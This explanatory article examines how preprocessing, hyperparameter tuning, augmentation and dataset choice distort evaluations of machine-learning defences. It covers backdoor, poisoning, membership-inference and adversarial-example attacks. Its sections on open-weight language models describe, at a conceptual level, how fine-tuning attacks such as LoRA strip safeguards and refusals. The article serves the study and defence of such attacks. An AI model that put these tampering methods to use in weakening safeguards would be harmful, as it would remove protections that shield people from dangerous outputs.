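# Why preprocessing and tuning can make a machine-learning defence look effective on one dataset and fail on another

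## What a defence test measures and what it leaves unstated

A machine-learning defence is a method meant to protect a model from a stated kind of attack. It may change the model's training or filter its inputs. To test a defence, researchers attack one model with it and one without, then compare the models on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model gets right. A useful defence greatly lowers the attack success rate while reducing clean accuracy only slightly. Researchers need both measures because even a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label is very hard to fool by editing pictures.

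Both models also depend on many other choices, such as how to resize the images, which training algorithm to use, when to stop training and which of several tested settings to keep. The evaluation pipeline is every choice in a test other than the defence and the attack. Research groups make these choices differently, which affects their results. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call results in the field "routinely incomparable" because papers rest on different assumptions and methods.

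A test also needs a stated attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every defence should come with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of safety is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and therefore testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed using that knowledge. Even then, a failed attack is limited evidence, because the defence holds only if no attack within the threat model succeeds, and researchers can try only some of them. The highest attack success rate they measure is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker might achieve.

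### The attacks

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters at test time so that a trained model gets them wrong. With images, researchers usually allow only small changes. An altered image x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original image x is at most a small limit ε. Under one common distance measure, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε.

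In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples so that the model trained on them makes errors. The attacker may want to cause widespread errors or to make the model mislabel a single chosen picture.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class, so the model learns to link the patch to that class. The model behaves normally on pictures without the patch, so testing its accuracy on them does not expose the backdoor.

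Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss (its measured error) on the examples it learns from, so a simple attacker guesses "yes" if a record's loss is below a threshold. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, a correct "yes" can reveal a diagnosis.

The last kind of attack targets published language models. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), anyone can train the model further, and a few harmful examples can be enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" for both this kind of training and direct interference with the model's internal representations. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive further training by others. To measure it, researchers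 typically score how harmful the model's answers are instead of calculating an attack success rate, and test the model's general ability instead of its clean accuracy.

### The datasets

Most of the image experiments use a few labelled datasets. MNIST, the easiest, contains greyscale handwritten digits centred on a plain background. SVHN also has ten digit classes, but its digits come from colour photographs of house numbers, with uneven light and often part of a neighbouring digit at the edge.

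CIFAR-10 is the standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equal classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same kind in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. Traffic-sign sets contain photographs of road signs. Some signs are much more common than others, and two classes can differ only in the direction of an arrow. ImageNet, in its usual version, has more than a million large photographs in 1,000 classes. They vary in size and shape, so researchers have to crop or resize them before training.

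An attack cannot always be repeated at the same poisoning rate on a second dataset. If the attacker can poison only one class, the maximum rate is that class's share of the training data, which is smaller when there are more classes. Poisoning 1% of the training data means poisoning a tenth of one class on CIFAR-10, but all of it on CIFAR-100. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit when planning their own experiments for *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences. On ImageNet, an attack confined to one class could not reach the poisoning rates they used for other attacks, even with every image in the class poisoned.

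### Where the pipeline enters

The pipeline affects a test at four places, beginning with data preparation. Preprocessing is a fixed change to every input before it reaches the model, such as resizing, compressing, or normalising (shifting and scaling the pixel values to a standard range). This can alter the attack as well as the image. Compressing a photograph may remove tiny pixel changes, so it matters whether the attacker edits the photograph before compression or the model's input after it. Normalising also matters, because the same budget ε allows different amounts of change on raw and normalised pixel values. Some researchers propose compression as a defence. In their tests, it counts as the defence rather than part of the pipeline, so the undefended model must be tested without it.

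The training recipe is the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the architecture and the data augmentation. Augmentation means random changes to training inputs, such as flips and crops, that researchers assume to be label-preserving. This means the original label should still be correct after the change, which is true for a mirrored cat but not for a mirrored "turn left" sign. Recipes differ widely in the work on poisoning. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reviewed the original papers behind four attacks. Only two of the four normalised the data at all, one used augmentation, two used stochastic gradient descent (a standard optimiser), and one trained a model from scratch. These differences mostly did not reflect different attackers or aims, so ranking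 the four attacks by their published success rates would have meant comparing their pipelines as well as the attacks themselves.

The next step is tuning hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that people or a search procedure choose and that the model does not learn from the data. Model selection is the rule for choosing one setting, or one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), among those tried. The rule is easy to overlook, but it can determine the reported result. When Hossain and colleagues attack a language model, they search over 40 trials and keep the one with the most harmful answers, provided that the model's score on a general-ability test has fallen by no more than 10% from its starting value. Without that condition, the same 40 trials could lead to a different choice and a different result. Their rule picks settings for the attacker,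 but a team tuning a defence also needs a rule, and must apply it to data other than the final test inputs to keep luck out of the score. The amount of tuning matters too, because a team that tries thirty settings for its own defence and one for the undefended model has put the two through different pipelines, even if every other choice matches.

Papers differ in how they calculate "attack success rate". Carlini and colleagues note that some count an altered picture only if the model had classified the original correctly, while others count any change in the prediction. The two rules can give different rates for the same model, especially if it has poor accuracy on unaltered pictures. For backdoors, Abad and colleagues divide the number of times the backdoor activates by the number of inputs with the trigger. A tester still has to decide how to treat pictures that already belonged to the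 target class, since the model would probably have given them that label without the trigger. A tester also has to choose how many runs to average. Schwarzschild and colleagues use 100 trials for each figure in their main experiments and draw the model checkpoint and target image afresh for each trial, because an attack may do unusually well on a single target.

Clean accuracy is also ambiguous. In a backdoor test, it often means how accurately a model trained on poisoned data classifies clean images. A developer who adopts the defence will usually have clean training data, so Abad and colleagues ask authors to report how the defence affects clean accuracy when there is no backdoor.

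### The effect of a defence in symbols

A measured result depends on all of this, so write it as M(d, a, p, D), where d is the defence, a the attack with its settings, p the pipeline and D the dataset. Let M be an attack success rate, averaged over enough runs that chance is not a worry, and let d = 0 mean no defence. The effect of the defence is then

E(d, a, p, D) = M(0, a, p, D) − M(d, a, p, D).

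A positive E means that the defence lowers the attack success rate. Both terms use the same attack, pipeline and dataset, and only the defence changes. For an adaptive attack, "the same attack" has to mean an attacker with the same aims and resources who is free to adjust to each model. If clean accuracy replaces attack success, the same expression gives the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence.

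Suppose a team builds a backdoor defence that filters out suspicious images before training. The team trains a model with the filter, for many epochs and with random crops, and finds that the trigger rarely works. It does not train an undefended model for comparison. Instead, it copies the success rate from the paper that introduced the attack, where the model was trained for less time and without crops. It then credits the filter with the difference between the two rates.

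Call the older paper's pipeline q and the team's own pipeline p. The team has computed M(0, a, q, D) − M(d, a, p, D). Adding and subtracting M(0, a, p, D) splits this into two parts:

M(0, a, q, D) − M(d, a, p, D) = [M(0, a, q, D) − M(0, a, p, D)] + [M(0, a, p, D) − M(d, a, p, D)].

The second bracket is E(d, a, p, D), the effect of the filter under the team's pipeline. The first is the change that longer training and random crops make to an undefended model. The team knows only the sum of the two, so the filter's effect could be any value, including zero, with the first bracket making up the rest. If the team's recipe makes the attack easier, the first bracket is negative and the subtraction understates the filter's effect. The team can separate the two effects with one more run, using its own pipeline without the filter.

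That run shows what the filter adds under p, but the filter can add a different amount under q. Suppose that crops alone would stop the trigger, and that the filter alone would too. The filter then looks excellent under q, which has no crops, but adds almost nothing under p, where the crops already stop the trigger. Both measurements are correct, because the filter's effect depends on the pipeline. To check for this overlap, a tester needs results for all four combinations of pipeline (p or q) and filter (on or off).

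Datasets raise the same difficulty in a harder form. On a second dataset D′ the effect is

E(d, a, p, D′) = M(0, a, p, D′) − M(d, a, p, D′),

and neither term on the right appears in the expression for D. Someone who knows E on D exactly has, as far as the arithmetic goes, learned nothing about its size on D′, or even its sign. The one limit comes from D′ itself: a defence cannot lower the attack success rate by more than the undefended rate, so where the attack hardly works to begin with, even a perfect defence will show a small effect. To carry a result from D to D′ one needs a further premise, namely that the two datasets are alike in whatever the defence relies on. The team's filter might look for training images that differ from the rest of their class. That could work well on centred digits and throw out many innocent pictures where a class contains every angle and background. Whether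 it does is something to find out on D′.

Writing the same p on both sides is also ambiguous. Pipelines rarely move between datasets unchanged, since image sizes and the averages used for normalising differ. "The same pipeline" can mean the same values, such as one learning rate everywhere, or the same procedure, such as repeating one search over learning rates on each dataset. These can give different values of E on D′, and readers can't tell which is meant if a paper reports only "identical settings".

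## Four views on how defences should be set up for comparison

Before comparing several defences, a tester has to decide who picks the settings. The tester can keep the settings chosen by each defence's developers, tune each defence separately, or run every defence under one common setup. The tester can also let the attacker pick the settings, within the limits of the threat model. Each option has serious advocates, who mostly admit its drawbacks.

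### Published defaults

Abad and colleagues compared backdoor defences using the default hyperparameters in each defence's official code, which they call the "only fair (and realistic)" option. They had found that most developers set these values by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation.

Testing a backdoor defence with its default settings is realistic because users know too little to tune it well. Tuning requires a score to improve, and the obvious one is the attack success rate, which can't be measured without inputs that carry the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious dataset doesn't have the trigger and doesn't know whether there is one. They can check clean accuracy on a few trusted images, but a defence that does nothing also passes that check. So they will probably run the code with the defaults, and a tester who tunes against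 a known trigger reports a result that the user could not have obtained.

Using default settings also takes less computing time than tuning. Abad and colleagues used one group of settings per defence, and the successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing. Ten groups per defence would have taken over four and a half years.

Abad and colleagues concede that using defaults probably made them underestimate several defences. A defence loses little at its default settings if its developers worked on data much like the test data, but it may lose a lot if the data were very different. A ranking at defaults therefore partly reflects how closely the test data resemble each defence's development data. Developers tested over 73% of the 183 defences in the survey on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so for most of them ImageNet is very different from the data their developers used.

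### Equal tuning

People who favour tuning think that fitting a defence to the dataset is part of the method, just as an ordinary classifier should be judged with a learning rate chosen for its own data. Abad and colleagues accept a version of this in their guidelines, where they ask anyone who tunes one defence to spend the same effort on all the others. They also remark that in many industrial settings a defence tailored to one application is often more reliable than a general one. They offer this as an observation rather than an experimental result, but if it is right, a tester who forbids tailoring removes what makes some defences work.

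The undefended model and any older defence used as a baseline need tuning too. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues this for defences against membership inference. The usual baseline there is DP-SGD, a training algorithm that clips each example's contribution to every update and adds random noise. With enough noise, DP-SGD has a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that limits how well any membership inference attack can do, but the noise also lowers accuracy. Developers of newer defences give up the guarantee and claim better accuracy.

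Aerni and colleagues object to how developers support that claim. Most developers compare their defence with a basic version of DP-SGD that has enough noise for a moderate guarantee, and therefore poor accuracy. None of the five evaluations the team examined included a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues propose setting a minimum accuracy close to that of the new defence, then tuning DP-SGD for the most privacy against real attacks at that accuracy. Since the new defence has no guarantee, they see no reason to demand a meaningful one from the baseline. DP-SGD tuned this way beat all five defences.

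DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy loses its distinctive advantage, a meaningful privacy guarantee. A smaller privacy parameter means a stronger guarantee, and most evaluations keep the parameter at 8 or below. Aerni and colleagues say that accuracy above roughly 91% on CIFAR-10 currently requires settings that can push it past 100 million, which guarantees nothing useful. Their experiments also took so much computing that they used only one dataset. They consider that enough to expose pitfalls, and it is, because a claim made on CIFAR-10 can be disproved on CIFAR-10. But it doesn't show whether tuned DP-SGD would also outperform other defences on other datasets.

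"Equal effort" is hard to define because it can mean an equal number of trials or an equally thorough search. Forty trials are enough to test every combination of six values for each of two hyperparameters, but with six hyperparameters, testing every combination of just two values each would take 64. Giving every method the same number of trials therefore favours simple methods, while searching equally thoroughly gives complicated methods more computation. The tester also has to tune against a particular attack, and the resulting defence may work against little else.

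### One shared setup

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, blame unfair comparisons partly on the diversity of settings in the field, which they warn can lead to "misleading, biased or even false conclusions". Their benchmark has one standard protocol for everything from data preparation to scoring. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, with five poisoning rates, for 11,492 evaluations. Later researchers can run one new method under the protocol and compare it with all those already tested.

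A shared setup should also resemble what a real victim would do. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their poisoning benchmark around common practice, with stochastic gradient descent, normalisation, random crops and horizontal flips. They cap the change to each pixel at 8 out of 255 and let backdoor attackers use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets. The benchmark compares attacks, but the same reasoning applies to defences. If everyone trains the same architecture for the same number of epochs, a method can't win just because its developers trained for longer.

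The shared recipe can still suit one method better than another, and the benchmark's rankings can change between datasets. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the convex polytope attack beat the feature collision attack by 33% to 22%. In the corresponding setting on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it lost by 14% to 49%. Schwarzschild and colleagues say the attacks are not easy to rank and call for a diverse set of benchmarks. They also kept the number of model pairs small and cut some tests from 100 trials to 25 so that researchers with modest computing resources could take part.

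Wu and colleagues say they leave out methods that have too many hyperparameters, or whose results vary too much under the same settings, because these are hard to implement and reproduce. That is understandable, but it removes the methods whose results probably depend most on the choice of setup.

### The attacker's choice

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies to open-weight language models the idea that whoever tests a defence should not normally choose the attacker's methods. It distinguishes average-case safety (whether an ordinary user might remove a safeguard by accident) from worst-case security (whether any adversary can remove it on purpose). It focuses on security because, if a model could help someone cause critical harm, failing to stop an adversary amounts to failing to prevent that harm.

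The attacker does the further training and so chooses the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of steps. The tester therefore has no good reason to hold them at convenient values. Qi and colleagues say developers can either test a broad claim against the whole range of possible modifications or make a narrower claim. Makers of safes make narrower claims. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

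An average over attacks can hide a complete failure against some of them. Qi and colleagues discuss a safeguard called TAR, which its developers tested against 28 attack configurations, reporting the mean. Two of the 28 used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices, and LoRA got past the safeguard. As a simplified example, if those two attacks had always succeeded and the other 26 had always failed, the mean success rate would be only about 7%, even though any attacker who used LoRA would get through.

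Hossain and colleagues likewise look for the greatest damage across nine kinds of tampering and many settings of each. They limit how much general ability the model can lose, so that the search doesn't settle on a model that complies with every harmful request but is too impaired to help much. They treat this limit as a practical guard against overfitting to the harmfulness score, and accept that a successful attack need not always meet it.

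Qi and colleagues admit that it is hard for any attack test to cover every possible configuration. Searching also takes a lot of compute. Forty trials for each of nine attacks on 21 models comes to 7,560 runs, and Hossain and colleagues still worked mainly with models of up to 8 billion parameters. A worst-case figure also doesn't reflect the benefit of a safeguard that only makes attacks harder or protects well-meaning users from accidents. Qi and colleagues think such safeguards may be worth having, as long as developers don't claim that they do more than this.

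### Combining the views

Testers can combine some of these approaches. Aerni and colleagues tune their baseline, use adaptive attacks, and score those attacks on the most vulnerable training examples. They avoid the average because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from other people's records being safe.

Hossain and colleagues first run defences at their published defaults while searching for the best attack settings. They then tune two of the defences as well. This tuning uses a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, because developers had designed several of the defences for weaker attackers.

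Write d_θ for a defence with settings θ, and M(d_θ, a) for the harmfulness score after attack a, leaving out the pipeline and dataset because they stay fixed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the weakened attack a* that does the most damage to the undefended model.
2. Choose the settings θ* that make M(d_θ, a*) as small as possible.
3. Search again for the attack that makes M(d_θ*, a) as large as possible, at both weakened and full strength.

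In the last step, the attacker can respond to the tuned defence. In these tests, tuning helped in several cases against the weakened attack, but neither defence withstood the full-strength attack.

A defender with unlimited computing would instead look for the settings that achieve min_θ max_a M(d_θ, a), where the strongest attack does the least damage. If the searches are thorough, the three-step procedure cannot produce a lower score than this minimum. It may produce a higher one, making the defence look weaker than it could be, because step 2 considers only one attack. The shortcut is understandable, since a full search with forty settings on each side would take 1,600 attack runs for every defence and model.

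Using a shared recipe is harder to reconcile with tuning each method, because both determine the same settings. Running the same search for every method is a compromise, but the result then depends on the search budget. More importantly, the four setups measure different things, and a defence can win under one and lose under another. The attack success rates below are invented.

| Setup | Defence A | Defence B | What the figure is good for |
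|---|---|---|---|
| Published defaults, averaged over several datasets | 20% | 15% | Average usefulness to someone who installs the defence and changes nothing |
| Equal tuning | 4% | 12% | The best performance that each method can reach with that much effort |
| One shared setup | 10% | 14% | A ranking under that recipe |
| Attacker's choice | 70% | 35% | Security against a determined attacker |

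A researcher deciding which idea to develop further has good reason to pick A. A hospital with no one to tune a defence should pick B, as should anyone who expects a skilled attacker. The researcher and those who pick B could not agree on which defence is "better" until they noticed that they were reading different rows.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about purpose, and experiments won't settle that. The rest turns on matters of fact:

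- Does a transformation keep its meaning from one dataset to another? If a horizontal flip changes the correct label, as with the "turn left" sign, a tester cannot simply carry over a shared recipe like that of Schwarzschild and colleagues, and any published default that includes flips has the same problem.
- How much does the training recipe contribute? Published defaults often come with a recipe of their own. If recipes alone can move the attack success rate a long way, a comparison at defaults is largely a comparison of recipes, which strengthens the case for a shared setup.
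- Do settings chosen on one dataset work on another? If they usually do, defaults cost little and most tuning is wasted computing. If they usually don't, a poor result at defaults may only mean that the settings were wrong for the data.
- Can the dataset itself supply the good result? Equal tuning is no protection against this, because every method would be tuning on the same flattering data. Nor is a shared setup that contains only one dataset.
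- Did the tester run the attack well? A ranking of defences by attack success rate assumes that the attack was a fair trial of each one. If better settings for the same attack can break a defence that seemed to hold, then careful tuning of the defences and a perfectly uniform recipe will not rescue the ranking.

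## When an augmentation changes what the image shows

Horizontal flips are part of Schwarzschild and colleagues' shared recipe and suit the photographs in that benchmark, where each flip gives the model a new example without further data collection. But people tend to reuse such choices on other datasets. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, report that engineers mostly choose augmentations from experience or after a few trials, and that the standard set for ImageNet dates from 2012 and has changed little since.

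Whether a flip is safe depends on the data. Let y(x) be the true label of an image x, meaning the class that a careful person would pick from the dataset's list. A transformation T is label-preserving on a dataset D if

y(T(x)) = y(x) for every image x in D.

If T is random, the equation has to hold for every version of T that the training code might draw. Few augmentations meet this requirement. A random crop, for example, will sometimes miss the object entirely. In practice, an augmentation is acceptable if the equation fails rarely enough to ignore.

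Whether an augmentation keeps the labels correct depends on the dataset as well as the augmentation, because the dataset determines both the images and the classes. For example, flipping road photographs is harmless if the task is to say whether a sign is present, but it can make the label wrong if the task is to say which sign it is.

The equation fails if T(x) belongs to a different class, as when "turn left" becomes "turn right", or to no class at all, like a mirrored 7. The first failure usually does more damage.

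### Flips, rotations and shifts

Yang and colleagues call a transformation "safe" if it keeps the label. They consider flips safe for ordinary photographs but potentially unsafe for digits and text, such as the images in SVHN. Large rotations are also unsafe for digits, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Rotations of up to about 30 degrees help with most image classification tasks, so the strength of a change matters as well as its type. Changing the colours is safe unless colour separates two classes, as it can with road signs.

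Even shifting an image can change what it shows. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, trained models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, applying random changes from a list to the images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the list had 15 entries, including rotation and horizontal and vertical shifts. For SVHN, they cut it to 12. They dropped rotation because it can turn a 6 into a 9. They also dropped horizontal shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3, but kept vertical ones. The third operation they dropped blends two pictures under the label of one, and they didn't explain why they removed it.

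The same shift does no comparable harm on CIFAR-10, because half a truck is still recognisably a truck. On digits, the effect depends on the direction of the shift. An 8 that slides partly off the left edge looks like a 3, while one that slides partly off the right edge looks like a backwards 3, which isn't a digit. A shift could also move a neighbouring digit in an SVHN image closer to the centre while the image keeps the original digit's label. Pham and colleagues base their case for the shorter list on how digits look, not on a comparison of the two lists.

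### Flipping traffic signs

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) measured how unsuitable flips affect the recognition of road signs. They trained seven fairly simple classifiers, including a small neural network, to recognise 14 types of sign from 7,292 clear pictures of real signs. To test them, they simulated 12 kinds of bad conditions, such as rain, blur and a dirty lens, at five strengths each on 3,334 other pictures, which gave 200,040 test images. When they added flipped copies of the training pictures and retrained the classifiers, average recognition fell by 6.78%.

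They don't say whether that means percentage points. It probably does, because they report accuracy in percent and label similar changes elsewhere "accuracy change (%)". If the fall were relative, a classifier that started at 70% would have lost about 4.7 points, which is still a lot for an augmentation that people usually add to raise accuracy.

Of the 14 sign types, Temel and colleagues point to "no parking", which has one diagonal stripe, and "no stopping", which has two that cross, rather than the more obvious pair, "no left" and "no right". Flipping a no-parking sign makes its stripe slope the other way, which doesn't turn it into any other sign in the set. But one of the classifiers in effect learns a single template for each class, and a template that has to fit stripes in both directions looks like a cross. After training with flips, this classifier confused no-parking and no-stopping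 signs more often.

A modern network can learn that a class has two appearances, so it might avoid this mistake, which is a reason not to expect the same 6.78% from a larger model. The figure also includes the effect of vertical flips, since Temel and colleagues flipped pictures horizontally, vertically or both ways.

### The cost of a mirror-image pair

When two signs are mirror images, a better network doesn't help. Suppose that "turn left" and "turn right" signs are equally common and together make up a share q of the data. Suppose also that the training code flips each picture with probability p without changing its label, and that a mirrored left-turn picture looks exactly like a real right-turn picture.

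After augmentation, the pictures of left-pointing arrows come from two sources. A share 1 − p are real left-turn signs that the code didn't flip, and their labels are correct. The other p are flipped right-turn signs, which still have the label "turn right". So

P(label is "turn left" | arrow points left) = 1 − p.

At the usual setting of p = 1/2, this is a coin toss. The training data contain no information about which label goes with which arrow, so the best accuracy that a model can expect on the pair is 50%. If it gets everything else right, its overall accuracy is

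(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

When the pair makes up 10% of the data, the ceiling is 95%.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves a broader version of this result for classifiers that must give the same answer for an image and all its transformed versions. Within each such group, the classifier can be right about only one label, so it does best to choose the most common one, and its error is at least the share of images with other labels. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this bound. At p = 1/2, flip augmentation removes any benefit from using direction, though it doesn't force a model to ignore it.

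If p is below one half, most left-pointing arrows have the correct label. A model that always picks the most likely label can then get every sign right, so there is no longer a ceiling on its accuracy. But the labels are still noisy, with 30% of the pair's training labels wrong at p = 0.3. The model will probably need more data to learn the difference between the two signs, and a large network that trains for long enough may memorise the wrong labels.

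Swapping the labels fixes the problem. Whenever the code flips a left-turn sign, it changes the label to "turn right", and vice versa. Every label is then correct whatever the value of p, and both classes gain useful extra examples. This works only for signs with a mirror-image partner. The code should not flip a no-parking sign, because there is no label for its mirror image.

| What the training code does to the pair | Correct labels among left-pointing arrows | Best accuracy on the pair | Overall ceiling when q = 10% |
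|---|---|---|---|
| Flips half the pictures and keeps the labels | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Flips 30% of the pictures and keeps the labels | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Flips any share of the pictures and swaps the labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The problem gets worse if one sign is rarer than the other. Suppose left-turn signs make up 80% of the pair. At p = 1/2, the model does best by answering "turn left" to every arrow, which is right for 80% of the pair. It then gets every right-turn sign wrong, even though the overall ceiling at q = 10% rises to 98%. Lowering p to 0.3 doesn't fix this. Among right-pointing arrows, real right-turn signs contribute 0.2 × (1 − p) and flipped left-turn signs contribute 0.8 × p, so the flipped signs outnumber the real ones whenever p is above 0.2.

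Someone who tunes for average accuracy could easily miss this. If a balanced pair of left-turn and right-turn signs makes up 2% of the data, flipping lowers overall accuracy by at most one point. If flips also add two points on all the other signs, the average still rises by almost a point, and the tuning procedure will keep them even though the model now does no better than chance at telling the two turn signs apart.

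Mirroring digits does less harm. A backwards 3 or 7 doesn't look like any other digit, so the real 3s and 7s don't get competing labels, and mirroring doesn't impose the same ceiling. The model just trains partly on shapes that never appear in the test. Nearly symmetrical digits, such as 0 and 8, are almost unaffected. A backwards 2 can look like an angular 5, so a few labels may conflict, but far fewer than with the turn signs.

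### Withholding the harmful flips

In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a repair for a related problem. Their system uses the original photograph, the edited version and the written instruction for the edit to mark which parts an AI editor has changed. During training, the code flips both pictures and the mask that shows the correct answer half the time, but it doesn't change the instruction. After a flip, "remove the cup on the left" therefore refers to the wrong side.

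Zhuang and colleagues found flip-sensitive wording in 5.728% of the samples. If half the pictures are flipped, about 2.864% of samples have an instruction that contradicts the picture. This is a milder error than mislabelling a turn sign, because the mask is still correct and only one of the three inputs is wrong.

They then retrained the system without flipping those samples, changing nothing else. They scored both versions against masks that people had drawn for 1,500 edited pictures from each of two collections. They used F1, which is high only if the system marks most of the changed pixels and few unchanged ones. Removing those flips raised F1 by 1.31 points on AnyEdit, to 78.66%, and by 0.57 points on CrispEdit-2M, to 72.62%.

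The gains are modest, as expected from a correction to under 3% of the samples. F1 rose in 14 of the 16 categories of edit across the two collections, and fell by less than a point for background changes in both. Zhuang and colleagues take the agreement between the collections as a sign that the mismatch was real. That seems likely, but they report only one figure for each policy and don't show how much results varied between training runs. If all the categories come from the same two trained models, their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be. Zhuang and colleagues could also have kept the extra flipped examples by swapping "left" and "right" in the instruction, just as one would swap the labels on turn signs.

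### Crops that hurt some classes

Even on ordinary photographs, an augmentation can help most classes and harm a few. The standard augmentation for ImageNet, random resized cropping, cuts out a rectangle that covers a random share of the picture, as little as 8% by default, and rescales it to the usual size. This raises average accuracy, but Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that strong cropping could lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%.

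*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had already found signs of this. It compares five models trained with random resized crops against five trained with a fixed central crop. Across the 25 possible pairings, an average of 12.3% of classes did worse with random crops. In any pairing, some classes will do worse by chance, but 17 did worse in more than 70% of the pairings. "Cassette player" did worse every time, by an average of 22 points. There was no apparent pattern in the class names.

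In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in the harm from augmentation, but also that some of the harm wasn't real. They trained models with different lower limits on the crop size. For each class, they compared the best accuracy at any limit with the accuracy at the 8% default. On the original labels, accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes was on average 5 points lower at the default.

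ImageNet gives each picture only one label, though, and many pictures contain several objects or fit more than one class. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the models with corrected labels that count any reasonable answer as right, and the same 50 classes lost only 1 point. On the original labels, accuracy for "barn spider", for example, fell from 63% with mild crops to 47% with the strongest, but on the corrected labels the strongest crops gave the best accuracy. Cropping had mostly changed which of several acceptable answers the model gave.

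On the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy, and 37 still did on the corrected labels. These counts may be a little high. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so 4 points is two pictures, and picking the best crop setting for each class after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the drop.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the remaining harm with an example. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car". The model learns to call such pictures cars, and then misclassifies pictures from the "wheel" class. As with the turn signs, the augmentation makes one class look like another, but here it does so in only one direction.

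It also means that the crops that lower a class's accuracy come from images of another class. Balestriero and colleagues applied strong augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, but the other classes still lost accuracy. That makes sense if the harm to "wheel" comes from crops of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the crops for classes that the model was wrongly predicting more often, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected group of classes improved by 2.5%.

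The same crop setting can also have different effects on different datasets. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeats the cropping experiment, with random flips added, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Average accuracy rose with stronger cropping up to a point, then fell as accuracy on some classes dropped sharply. The fall was steeper than Balestriero and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. One suggested reason is the size of the pictures. Cropping away half of a 224 by 224 image leaves about 25,000 pixels, while cropping away half of a 32 by 32 image leaves 512, so "keep at least half" is not equally difficult on both. Differences in how the researchers implemented the crops could also explain the steeper fall.

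### What this does to a defence test

Suppose a defence's developers wrote its training code for CIFAR-10 and included flips. A tester uses that code on traffic signs and compares the defended model with an undefended one trained without flips. If two mirror-image signs, equally common, make up 10% of the data, the defended model can't be expected to exceed 95% accuracy. The tester sees a loss of up to five points in clean accuracy and attributes it to the defence, although the flips may have caused all of it.

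Adding flips to the undefended model makes the comparison fairer but not very useful, because neither model can then reliably distinguish left-turn signs from right-turn signs, and nobody should use such a pipeline for this task. Removing the flips for both models, or swapping the left and right labels on flipped turn signs for both, would be better.

The damaged model can also appear harder to attack. If an attack changes the answer on 60% of the pictures a model would otherwise get right, a perfect model tested on 1,000 pictures loses 600 correct answers. A model at the 95% ceiling starts with only 950 correct answers and loses 570. If the tester reports the share of all pictures that went from right to wrong, the attack success rate falls from 60% to 57%, but only because the damaged model was already getting 50 pictures wrong.

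Counting only the pictures that the model first classified correctly gives 60% for both models here. This is a better comparison, but it can still mislead, because the pictures that a damaged model still gets right may be the easier ones, and those may also be harder to attack.

The error can go the other way too. If the attacker wants the model to read "turn left" as "turn right", a model that guesses will do so half the time with no attack at all. A tester who counts all those answers as successes will report a 50% success rate for an attacker who did nothing. Separate clean accuracy figures for each class would reveal the problem in both cases. (Flips and crops can also disrupt a poisoning attack directly, which is a different effect.)

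Some researchers change their augmentation to fit the dataset. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) trained models with adversarial perturbations to increase the margin, the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. They used random crops on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and no augmentation on MNIST. They also flipped half the pictures in the two CIFAR sets, but none in SVHN. They don't explain this exception, but it is probably because SVHN contains digits, and many digits are no longer valid when mirrored.

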